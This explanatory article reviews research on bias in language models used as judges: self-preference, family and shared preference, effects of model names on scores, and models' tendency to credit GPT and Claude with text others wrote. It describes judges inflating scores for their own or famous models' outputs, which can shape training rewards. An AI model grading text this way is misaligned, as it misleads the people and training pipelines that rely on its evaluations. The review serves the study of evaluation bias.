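# Language models' bias toward the outputs of well-known generators

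## Language models as judges, and the preferences at issue

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers and companies also use these models to grade text. They give a model a question, an answer and some instructions, and the model grades the answer. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that wrote the text being judged is called the generator. Often one model fills both roles, so it grades its own work or chooses between that work and a competitor's.

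Several studies report that judges favour certain generators more than the quality of their text warrants. The favoured generator is sometimes the judge's own model, and sometimes a related model or one of a few famous models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. These effects can have different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### What a judge does

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives the question and a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical instruction, which is to rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge writes a few lines of reasoning and then a number, such as 7.

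In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. For example, if the question is why dough rises, the judge picks an answer explaining that yeast gives off gas and the dough traps it over one that attributes the rise to the warmth of the kitchen. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, describes pairwise comparison as the most common format, both for comparing models and for producing feedback to train them.

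*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, describes weaknesses in each format. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judges also show position bias, a tendency to choose the first text (or the second) regardless of its content. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Careful studies therefore run every comparison in both orders.

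### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of language models as judges. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed chatbots with the scores GPT-4 gave them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 gave itself 8.99 out of 10, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 7.90. The same table included ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Those ratings put Claude-v1 well above GPT-3.5-turbo, at 1178 against 1130. The two rankings therefore disagreed about which company's model was better. This does not prove a bias, because the voters and the judge saw different questions and GPT-3.5-turbo's lead on MT-Bench was only 0.04 of a point.

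Sometimes the judge and the model that wrote the baseline answers belong to the same family. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes the original version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts in which GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4.

Judges also help to train new models. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes filtering synthetic data among their uses. A developer has a model write many candidate answers, a judge grades them, and only the better ones go into the training set. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and training pushes the new model towards whatever earns high marks. Some developers use a separate reward model for this. Unlike a pairwise judge, it scores each response independently, and the higher score wins (*JudgeBench*, 2024). Bias has a greater effect in a reward than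 in a leaderboard, where it misleads readers, because the reward shapes how the next model writes. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) warn that a judge may promote its own style or policies in the systems it helps to train, which they name as a main risk.

### The first figures

The study of this bias begins with a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers to the MT-Bench questions from six models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) and had language models and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compare them. The main result was that, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%.

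In the same data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than the human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues called this "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges that did favour themselves also favoured some other models. Because the data were few and the differences small, they concluded that they could not determine whether the bias exists. They also expected a controlled experiment to be hard, since it would mean rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

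Their remark that judges "also favor other models" matters as much here as the two percentages. A judge that overrates its own text and one that overrates GPT-4's text can differ from human opinion by the same amount, so telling them apart requires more exact terms.

### Four effects

Suppose two models answer the earlier bread question. Model A is famous, and Model B, which is not, also serves as the judge. Human readers and two other judges from unrelated developers all give A's answer 8 out of 10 and B's answer 5. B, which sees no names on the texts, gives A's answer 8 and its own answer 7.

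**Self-preference** is the extra favour a judge shows its own model's text, beyond what the text's quality and its appeal to other judges explain. B shows self-preference even though it ranks A's answer above its own, because it scores its own answer two points higher than the other judges do and gives A's answer the same score as they do. Counting wins would hide this, since B voted for A's answer. If B had given A's answer 10, the extra two points would only show that B is a lenient marker. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same bias with a simulated judge that adds 0.25 to the score of its own texts. When two texts are of equal quality, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. When the judge's own texts are weaker than the rest, the same bias narrows the gap, which makes the judge's average scores look deceptively even.

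A model that votes for its own answer is not necessarily biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as the tendency of models to favour their own responses when they judge, a definition that leaves open what the favour should be measured against. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before giving a list, while GPT-3.5-Turbo simply gave a list. As judges, both models chose their own answer. The human rater had preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's, so only GPT-4's choice counts as an example of self-preference. Even that choice is weak evidence on its own, since both answers were good and the verdict came down to taste, so many such pairs are needed to show a self-preference.

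**Family preference** is the same extra favour for text by a different model from the same developer or lineage. An example would be if B again gave 7 where every other judge gave 5, but to an answer by B-mini, a smaller model from B's developer. This is not self-preference, because B did not write the answer, though the two may well have a common source. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that models with a common architecture or common training data might evaluate text similarly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a real instance. Four families of open models judged one another's answers in pairs, dividing one unit of support within each pair. The judge from the Yi family gave text by Yi models an average support of 0.497, slightly less than half, so on average it did not favour that text over the answers it was paired with, but the judges from the other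 three families gave the same text only 0.421.

**Shared preference** is favour that many different judges show for the same generator's text, beyond its quality, and it does not depend on a judge's relation to the text. If B and the two unrelated judges instead all gave A's answer 9 where human readers gave it 8, all three would be overrating it, though none of them wrote it or is related to A. If fame does bias judges, the bias should be expected to appear as shared preference when texts carry no name.

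Shared preference is also the easiest of the four to confuse with merit, because a generator that nearly every judge rates highly may just be good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose story elements from a fixed list and then graded one another's choices. Kimi K2.6 rated its own choices far above those of others, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's choices near the top. Chae and colleagues interpret this as a difference in quality. The judges' agreement is not enough to establish that, since judges can share a taste that human readers do not have. But it is evidence against the idea that only Kimi favored Kimi's choices.

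Two of these effects can also offset each other. If B overrates its own answer by one point and, like most judges, overrates A's answer by one point, B's direct comparison of the two has the same result as it would without bias.

The **name effect** is the change in a text's score when only its stated author changes. For example, B might give A's answer 8 when it carries no name and 9 when the line "written by A" is added. The answer itself is the same, so neither its quality nor its style can explain the extra point. The experimenter can also put A's name on B's answer, or B's name on A's. The effect can lower a score as well as raise it.

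Labels can affect a judge's preference even when they don't identify the generator. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the labels on two answers, Claude-v1 tended to favour whichever one was called "Assistant A". Their standard prompt told judges not to favour certain names.

If a Claude model gives more points to a text labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself, or it may be responding to Claude's reputation as any other judge would. Chae and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by labelling texts "your own selection" or "another language model", without naming a model. These labels isolate the difference between self and other, but they also remove reputation from the experiment. To study fame, an experimenter has to use the famous names and have judges from several developers read the labelled texts.

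### Who wrote it, and is it good?

All four effects concern how a judge evaluates the quality of a text. Attribution is a different task, in which a model predicts who wrote the text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a passage and asked each to pick its author from a list of ten candidates. They also asked each model whether it had written the passage, a yes-or-no question that tests self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from other models' text better than chance.

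A judge's score for a text need not depend on its guess about the author. B might attribute its own answer to A and still mark it down, or favour its own answer without identifying the author, simply because the wording suits it. The models in Bai and colleagues' study named GPT and Claude as the author far too often, which is a finding about attribution. It would bear on evaluation only with a further link, for instance if a judge guessed that A had written a text and raised the mark because of that guess. Such a link is plausible, but it needs its own test.

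### Where a bias could come from

A model's habits come from its training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large pretraining corpus, taken mostly from the web. The model's perplexity on such text, a measure of how hard the text is for it to predict, falls as training goes on. A corpus gathered after the release of ChatGPT can contain both discussion of the famous models and text that those models wrote.

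Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training makes it an assistant by training it on example answers and on preferences between answers, which may come from people or from a judge model. The developer selects this material, and although there is far less of it than pretraining data, it strongly affects the model's behaviour.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the replies, which is often the cheapest way to get example answers. Distillation can also happen unintentionally, when training data from the web includes text that a model wrote.

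Vicuna, one of the six models in the MT-Bench study, shows these stages together. Zheng and colleagues made it by taking LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, and training it further on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. With GPT-4 as the grader, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 2.61 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and the Vicuna of the same size scored 6.39. Training a smaller LLaMA on only about 3,000 selected conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, although its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style preferred by GPT-4 ("or approximately human"). A good part of the gain was real, since LLaMA's raw answers were often repetitive and people disliked them too. But GPT models supplied both the example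 answers and the marks, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the gain came from helping the user more rather than from sounding more like GPT.

The general question is whether a model's fame in the training data leads a judge to favour it. This requires that model A's outputs or name be common in what judge B was trained on, and that this exposure raise B's marks for A's text, or for text under A's name, above what the text deserves. The last condition is hard to establish because famous models are often famous for being good, and a judge that rates them highly may simply be right. Bai and colleagues proposed training data and distillation as possible reasons why models name GPT and Claude so often when guessing a text's author, but they could not test the idea. They also noted that it is unclear why training on GPT's text should make a model lean towards GPT in its guesses. A separate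 explanation is needed for why the same training should make a judge more generous to GPT's text.

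## Why models credit GPT and Claude with text that others wrote

In 2025, Bai and colleagues tested ten models on texts that didn't name their author. The models named GPT or Claude as the author almost every time, although other models had written most of the texts.

### Ten writers, ten guessers

The ten models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, and four models from Chinese developers: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, for a total of 1,000 texts at each length. The 20 prompts asked for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays, on topics such as renewable energy and a day in a smart city.

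Every model then answered both the yes-or-no question about whether it had written a text and the list question, which offered the ten names.

On the list question, the four GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the attributions for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, though they had written 40% of the texts. Reminding the evaluators that each text came from one of the ten models made little difference.

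Self-naming explains some of these answers, but not most of them. GPT-4.1 named itself for every text at both lengths, and Claude named itself far too often on the long ones. Each evaluator gave a tenth of the answers, so the six models from other developers gave 60% of them. On the long texts, those six named GPT or Claude at least 96% of the time, even assuming that all the other answers came from them.

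### Reading the scores

An evaluator that always answers "GPT-4.1" scores exactly 10%, because GPT-4.1 wrote 100 of the 1,000 texts. Any other fixed answer scores the same, and any mixture of answers that ignores the text does so on average. If an evaluator names model j in a share q_j of cases regardless of the text, and each model wrote a tenth of the texts, its expected accuracy is the sum of q_j × 1/10. This equals 1/10 because the shares add up to 1.

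The ten evaluators together scored just over 10%, so their guesses carried almost no information about the author. Even with 97.7% of their answers going to the four GPT and Claude models, they could have scored 42.3% by telling those four apart and placing their few other answers correctly, so the lean towards GPT and Claude does not by itself explain the low score.

Bai and colleagues report accuracies of 10.3% for the short texts and 10.9% for the long ones in their introduction, but swap the two figures in their results section. The introduction is probably right, because it fits the p-values in their appendix (0.75 for short texts and 0.34 for long ones). They also state that each figure rests on 10,000 predictions, but their confidence intervals and p-values match a sample of 1,000. With 10,000 independent predictions, luck would not easily explain the difference between 10.9% and 10%,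 though the difference would still be less than one percentage point.

On the yes-or-no question, an evaluator that always answers "no" scores 90%, because each model wrote only 100 of the 1,000 texts. The best evaluators only matched that score. Accuracy averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, although longer texts should contain more clues.

Models achieved high accuracy mostly by answering "no." DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said they had written a text, even when they had. GLM claimed nearly half of everything it read. Gemini answered mostly "yes" on the long texts, and the lowest accuracy at that length was 11.4%, close to the 10% that always answering "yes" would score. Bai and colleagues therefore also computed F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of its own texts that it claims. Always answering "yes" gives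 an F1 of about 18%, and no model reached 30%.

### What the reasoning traces contain

Bai and colleagues examined the reasoning that GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM wrote out. On the list question, the models often put GPT, Claude and Gemini in a "top tier" and linked high-quality writing with those families. GLM described one candidate as a Chinese model that might have limitations in English. The models also sometimes judged candidates by parts of their names, taking "flash" in Gemini 2.5 Flash to mean speed over depth or dismissing GPT-4.1-mini as less sophisticated.

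The traces suggest that models credit GPT or Claude because they judge the text to be good and associate good text with top models. However, a trace is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. A language model also coded the traces, and its instructions gave GPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of top-tier models, which may have influenced its coding. Prestige alone cannot explain the pattern, because the traces rank Gemini with the other two, yet it received at most 2.3% of the attributions on long texts. The word "flash" in its name may have counted against it.

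In one trace, GPT-5 credited Claude with a text that Gemini had written, on the grounds that Claude often uses phrases of the form "not merely X but Y". Bai and colleagues counted "not merely" in the 500-word texts and found that Gemini used it most and Claude had no such habit. They suggest that GPT-5 either made up the association or never saw the phrase correctly attributed in training. The count covers only one version of Claude, so the association might also come from another version that does have the habit.

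GPT-5's reasoning about itself was no better. It sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name, on the mistaken grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model. On the yes-or-no question, it leaned towards "no" because it reasoned that one should not claim authorship without certainty, so its answer reflected caution more than anything in the text.

### Three explanations, one of them tested

Besides training data and distillation, Bai and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Models may be unaware that they or the other candidates exist, or current architectures may lack something needed for a sense of "this is me", such as a lasting memory.

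The researchers could test only the lack of awareness. They asked each model "Who are you?" ten times, and what each of the ten model names referred to. Nine models named their own family every time, while GLM did so in half of its answers and called itself Claude in the other half. That may explain why GLM claimed so many texts, since it also associated Claude with good writing.

Ignorance of the other models is a poor explanation for why evaluators seldom credit them. All ten evaluators recognised DeepSeek's name as consistently as Claude's, yet they attributed hardly any text to DeepSeek.

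Models might guess GPT and Claude regardless of the text because those names are frequent in the pretraining corpus, but researchers would need to examine the corpus to find out. Bai and colleagues also suggest that developers may have deliberately trained some commercial models not to claim authorship. This would help to explain the many "no" answers, but not why the models then guessed GPT and Claude.

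### Earlier tests of self-recognition

Two studies from 2024 had already reached conflicting conclusions about whether models can recognise their own text. One of them, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng), tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. It then had to pick out its own summary from a pair in which the other was by a different model or a human.

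GPT-4 correctly distinguished its own summaries from those written by others 73.5% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. All three were best at distinguishing their summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of either GPT model.

The models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw one summary at a time. GPT-4's average confidence that it had written one of its own summaries was 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim every summary as their own, including those written by humans. Newer models showed the same two patterns when Bai and colleagues later asked them a yes-or-no question.

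Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models and found no general ability to recognize their own answers. They based the test on the security questions a bank might use to check a customer's identity. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it tell its own reply from another model's. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or a company. Each model then tried to pick its own answer out of two, three or five.

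On some questions, a model picked out its own answers more than 90% of the time, often because it had an obvious verbal habit. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user, for example, and Claude 3 Opus tended to begin with a mild refusal. These habits did not fully explain the results, since both models picked their own answers more often than chance even when the habits were absent. But at most five of the ten models scored above 70% on any one question.

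When Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they had written, weaker models regularly picked the answers of stronger ones. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers instead asked the models which answer they preferred.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the best answer and calling it their own. They suggest, as a conjecture, that preference training is responsible. This training pushes a model towards high-reward answers, so any such answer may look like something it would write. If different developers' human raters have similar tastes, their models will also agree on which answers are best. Davidson and colleagues had no independent measure of answer quality. They relied on a resemblance between the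 models' ranking and public leaderboards, and GPT-4 did not fit that pattern.

### How the same rule gives different results

If models claim whichever text is better, that would explain much of the conflict. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in the summary experiment. Human raters chose its summaries over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%. If GPT-4 claimed the better summary, it would seem good at self-recognition, and the weaker models would fail against it. But under this rule, GPT-4 should also have found Llama 2's summaries easier to rule out than GPT-3.5's, and it did not.

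Davidson and colleagues point to other differences from the study by Panickssery and colleagues. The earlier study used few models and one kind of text, and its summaries were short and uniform, with one sentence for XSUM and three or four brief lines for CNN/DailyMail. Its comparison texts also included human writing, which was the easiest for all three models to tell apart from their own. Davidson and colleagues compared models only with other models, on tasks that ranged from writing poems to counting vowels.

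*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question, tested 21 models on summaries, chat replies, answers to safety-related questions, and code. It used each model's rating on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, as a proxy for quality. When models had to pick their own text from a pair, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the evaluator's rating exceeded the other writer's. When the other writer was much stronger, accuracy fell below chance, as the rule predicts.

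But the rating gap accounted for only a quarter to a third of the variation in each evaluator's accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues then estimated how accurate each evaluator would be against a writer with the same rating. The average estimated accuracy was 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts, where chance is 50%. Of 23 evaluator set-ups, 21 scored above chance on pairs and 19 on single texts. Some of this margin may not come from recognition, because two models with equal ratings can still differ on a particular text and the researchers did not control for length or correctness. Even so, "no self-recognition" is too strong a summary for most of these models.

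The results also depend on how the question is worded and scored. Bai and colleagues asked whether the model had written the text, without saying how often the answer would be yes. St. Amand and colleagues told each model that half of the texts were its own, and gave its own texts and other texts equal weight in the score, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. Under these conditions, GPT-4.1, which had named itself as the author of every text when choosing from a list of ten names, had an estimated accuracy of 60% at distinguishing its own texts from those of an equally rated writer. Kimi K2 without extended reasoning stayed at 50%.

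The quality rule also applies to code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), a model saw two programs for the same task and had to pick the one it had written. When the other program came from GPT-5, Claude Haiku was right only 31.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 30.5%. Both usually claimed GPT-5's program because it was longer and had more documentation. GPT-5 identified its own code 81.9% of the time against Grok's, but did no better than chance against Gemini's, which also has documentation.

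A habit of judging authorship by quality could explain both these results and those of Bai and colleagues, which appear to contradict them. Given a pair, DeepSeek claimed GPT-5's good work as its own, but it almost never named itself when given a list of ten names. An evaluator that goes by quality can credit the better text in a pair only by claiming it. With ten names to choose from, it can credit good text to a model with a higher reputation. This is only a plausible explanation, because no experiment has yet put both questions to the same models about the same texts.

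### Newer results on naming the author

*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) is the study closest to a replication of the ten-name task, but its result was very different. Without training for the task, Claude named the model behind a piece of political analysis with an average F1 of 70.4%, where chance is 20%. It recognised 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. Llama reached only about 24% on the same task. Claude's result shows that a model can sometimes name another, but it may not carry over to ordinary writing, because the texts all came from one system that assigned its models fixed roles.

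Models can also guess more accurately when a writer's name is familiar. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the human author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct author for 40 of 71 stories by writers whose names it had rated as familiar, but for only 1 of 135 stories by other writers. Gemini 4 Argon's results were almost the same. In Bai and colleagues' study, by contrast, models favored the familiar names regardless of who had written the text.

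A model that misidentifies a text's author may still have information about who wrote it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports signals in models' internal activations that help a separate classifier distinguish a model's own news summaries from human ones. That task is easier, though, than distinguishing a model's text from another model's.

### Does recognition cause preference?

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 to pick out its own XSUM summaries. Its self-recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Across many training runs, the two scores rose and fell roughly together. The researchers present this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference but acknowledge that the correlation alone does not prove it.

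In one control run, researchers trained GPT-3.5 to choose whichever CNN/DailyMail summary had more vowels. Its self-recognition score on those articles fell from 0.48 to 0.18, and its self-preference score fell from 0.43 to 0.17, even though counting vowels teaches a model nothing about authorship. The model may instead have been judging both authorship and quality by whatever feature training had last taught it to look for.

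St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. They then used it as a judge on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which judges rank answers. It ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher than before. Training it to recognise its own text raised its own answers by up to 0.76 places. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training. The Qwen result makes recognition a more convincing cause of the preference, because the judge came to favour the text it had learned to claim. But in the vowel experiment, training on one choice easily spilled over into another, and that could have happened here as well.

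Bai and colleagues argue that recognition is unlikely to be the main reason for self-preference, because their results suggest that models cannot recognise their own text. They consider familiar style a better candidate. Later evidence of modest recognition weakens their premise, but a judge that is right 60% of the time still has a weak basis for a strong preference. Chae and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that self-preference depends on whether a text is marked as the judge's own, which an explicit label can do even if the judge doesn't recognise the text.

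## How a model's name on a text changes its score

An experimenter can measure the name effect by having a judge score the same text under two names. Because only the name changes, the experimenter does not need to decide how good the text is. A judge's scores vary a little from one reading to the next, so each text needs several readings under each name. In pairwise comparison, the experimenter also swaps the names so that each answer carries each name once.

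It is harder to work out why a score moved. Suppose judge i reads a text of quality q that carries the name of model j. A simple account of the score is:

score = q + a_i + r_j + s_i

Here a_i is the judge's general leniency, r_j is the reputation of the name, and s_i is the bonus the judge adds only when j is its own model. When Claude reads a text labelled "Claude", its score includes both r and s, while a GPT judge's score for the same text includes only r. Comparing how much the name changes each judge's score therefore gives an estimate of s, as long as the name has the same reputation with both judges.

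The choice of baseline also matters, because the mere presence of a label may affect a judge's scores. *BiasScope* (2026) calls the effect "compassion fade" and defines it as a difference between judgments made with well-known model names, such as GPT-4 and Claude, and judgments made with anonymous identifiers. An invented model name is a useful third condition because it is a label with no reputation.

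### Blog posts under exchanged names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then judged all 30 posts under four conditions: no names, true names, and two sets of false names. The first false set credited ChatGPT's posts to Gemini, Gemini's to Claude, and Claude's to ChatGPT. The second rotated the names the other way. The judges voted for the best post under each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

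The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them. Claude gave its own posts 46.7% of its votes when they carried no name, 60% under its own name, 54.15% under ChatGPT's name and 18.48% under Gemini's. Gemini's votes for its own posts fell from 45.3% without a name to 11.32% under its own name, and rose to 51.35% under Claude's.

Saraf and colleagues report swings of up to 50 percentage points in the votes but only 12 in the ratings. Among the ratings, informativeness moved most and conciseness hardly at all. The gap between votes and ratings is partly due to the method, because a small change of opinion can move a whole vote, and a vote for one post is a vote lost by the other two. A gain for "Claude" may therefore partly be a loss for "Gemini". Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes when they had no name, 11.32% when they were labeled "Gemini" and 51.35% when they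 were labeled "Claude", so most of the swing between the two labels was a penalty for the name "Gemini".

Saraf and colleagues also claim that, in the first false set, the judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. Two of their figures contradict this. Gemini gave 51.35% of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", and Claude gave 54.15% of its votes to posts labelled "ChatGPT". If these judges took the labels at face value, both voted mostly for what they thought was a competitor's work. (The posts were in fact their own, so a liking for their own style may have helped.)

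The true-name condition also gives little evidence that a model favors text because it carries the model's own name. Showing the names raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13.3 points, but it also raised ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts by 11 points. Claude's reputation could therefore account for nearly all of the rise in its votes for itself.

Saraf and colleagues tested only ten titles and give no confidence intervals or significance tests. The vote shares are not multiples of 10%, so each judge must have voted on each title more than once, but repeating votes on the same ten titles does little to show how the judges would vote on others. The study is decent evidence that names influenced these three judges, but the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable.

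### "Your own" and "another language model"

Chae and colleagues tested their anonymous labels, which name no model, on selections of story elements of similar quality. For each judge, they made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model. The scores the judge had given the two without labels had to be within 0.25 of a point overall and within one point on each of four criteria. Each of the ten judges then evaluated every selection in its pairs three times under each of the two labels, for a total of 4,800 evaluations.

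The "your own" label raised scores by between 0.29 and 0.57 of a point on a seven-point scale, depending on the criterion and on who had made the selection. The averages over all four criteria show how little the true source mattered:

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

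All ten judges gave higher scores to texts labelled "your own" than to texts labelled "another language model". The design separates a self label from a famous name, but a judge told that a text is its own might still associate it with its own name, and for Claude or GPT that name could have a good reputation. However, the same shift appeared in Mistral Large 3 and two Qwen models. Reputation could explain all ten results only if every judge rated its own name above other models in general, which would itself be a form of self-favouring.

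This gap arose differently across judges. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both, but by less for selections labelled as its own.

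Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and its novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Telling a model that it wrote a text can also lower the score it gives. In a larger study, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, under ten different attributions. Compared with when they saw no source, OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more with statements it was told it had written, while DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral agreed less with statements they were told they had written.

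These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Germani and Spitale compared a self label with no label, while the main result of Chae and colleagues compares it with an "other" label. A judge can score text labelled as its own below unlabelled text but above text labelled as another model's, as Llama did. The tasks also differed. Chae and colleagues asked models to rate quality, while Germani and Spitale asked how far they agreed with a statement. In one case, DeepSeek gave 50% agreement to a statement by Grok 2 supporting Taiwan's independence when it saw no source, and 0% when told that it had written the statement itself. It explained that the position contradicts the One-China policy. The label seems to have led DeepSeek to judge whether it ought to be making the statement rather than whether the statement was reasonable.

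### Real names and newer judges

Tests on 2026 models have found much smaller effects than those on the votes in the blog-post study. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used four texts he had written without help from a language model and changed only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude.md". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored the writing out of 10. They read every text 152 times under each of six filenames, three of which named a language model.

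The judges did not consistently give higher marks to texts that carried their own names. Replacing a competitor's name with the judge's own lowered the marks Sol gave by 0.04 and Sonnet's by 0.10, and raised Argon's by 0.05. Competitors' names had larger effects. Compared with a filename that named no model, they raised Sonnet's marks by 0.28 and lowered Argon's by 0.18.

These averages hide large differences between texts. Sonnet marked a book extract 0.56 lower under its own name than under a competitor's, but it marked an exam answer 0.75 higher. With so many repetitions, such gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but four texts are too few to predict what would happen with other texts.

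Popov therefore ran a second study on 90 texts by the three models' families. Argon scored its own family's texts 0.16 higher when they carried the family's name than when they carried a competitor's. The effect was only 0.02 for Sol, and Sonnet showed no clear effect. All three judges scored texts slightly lower, by 0.11 to 0.13, under a language model's name than under a human name.

For comparison, the 12-point swing in Saraf and colleagues' ratings equals 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The newer judges may be less sensitive to names, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Popov's judges saw one document at a time, and the name appeared only in a filename. How the judge receives the text may also matter. In a small check on the exam answer, Popov found almost no difference between Claude's name and no name when the text was part of the prompt (5.58 against 5.57). When the judge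 opened the text as an uploaded file, Claude's name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

Showing judges the correct model names also did not strengthen self-preference in a medical test. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to 200 questions from practising doctors, once without names and once with the correct name on every answer. They measured how much higher each judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges ranked it. The average gap was 1.24 positions without names and about 0.09 less with them.

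That measure captures an own-name bonus but would miss a boost that a name gets from every judge because of its reputation. If the name "Claude" moved Claude's answer up one place with every judge, Claude's ranking of the answer and the other judges' ranking would rise together, and the gap between them would stay the same. The result of Ansari and colleagues therefore counts against a large own-name bonus but doesn't settle whether a famous name helps with all judges.

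### One reputation or several?

If judges had all absorbed the same reputations from web discussion of models, the same names should change their scores in roughly the same way. The blog-post study fits this idea, because all three judges scored texts higher under the name "Claude" and lower under "Gemini". But the penalty for Gemini seems at odds with the reasoning traces in which models placed it in the top tier alongside GPT and Claude.

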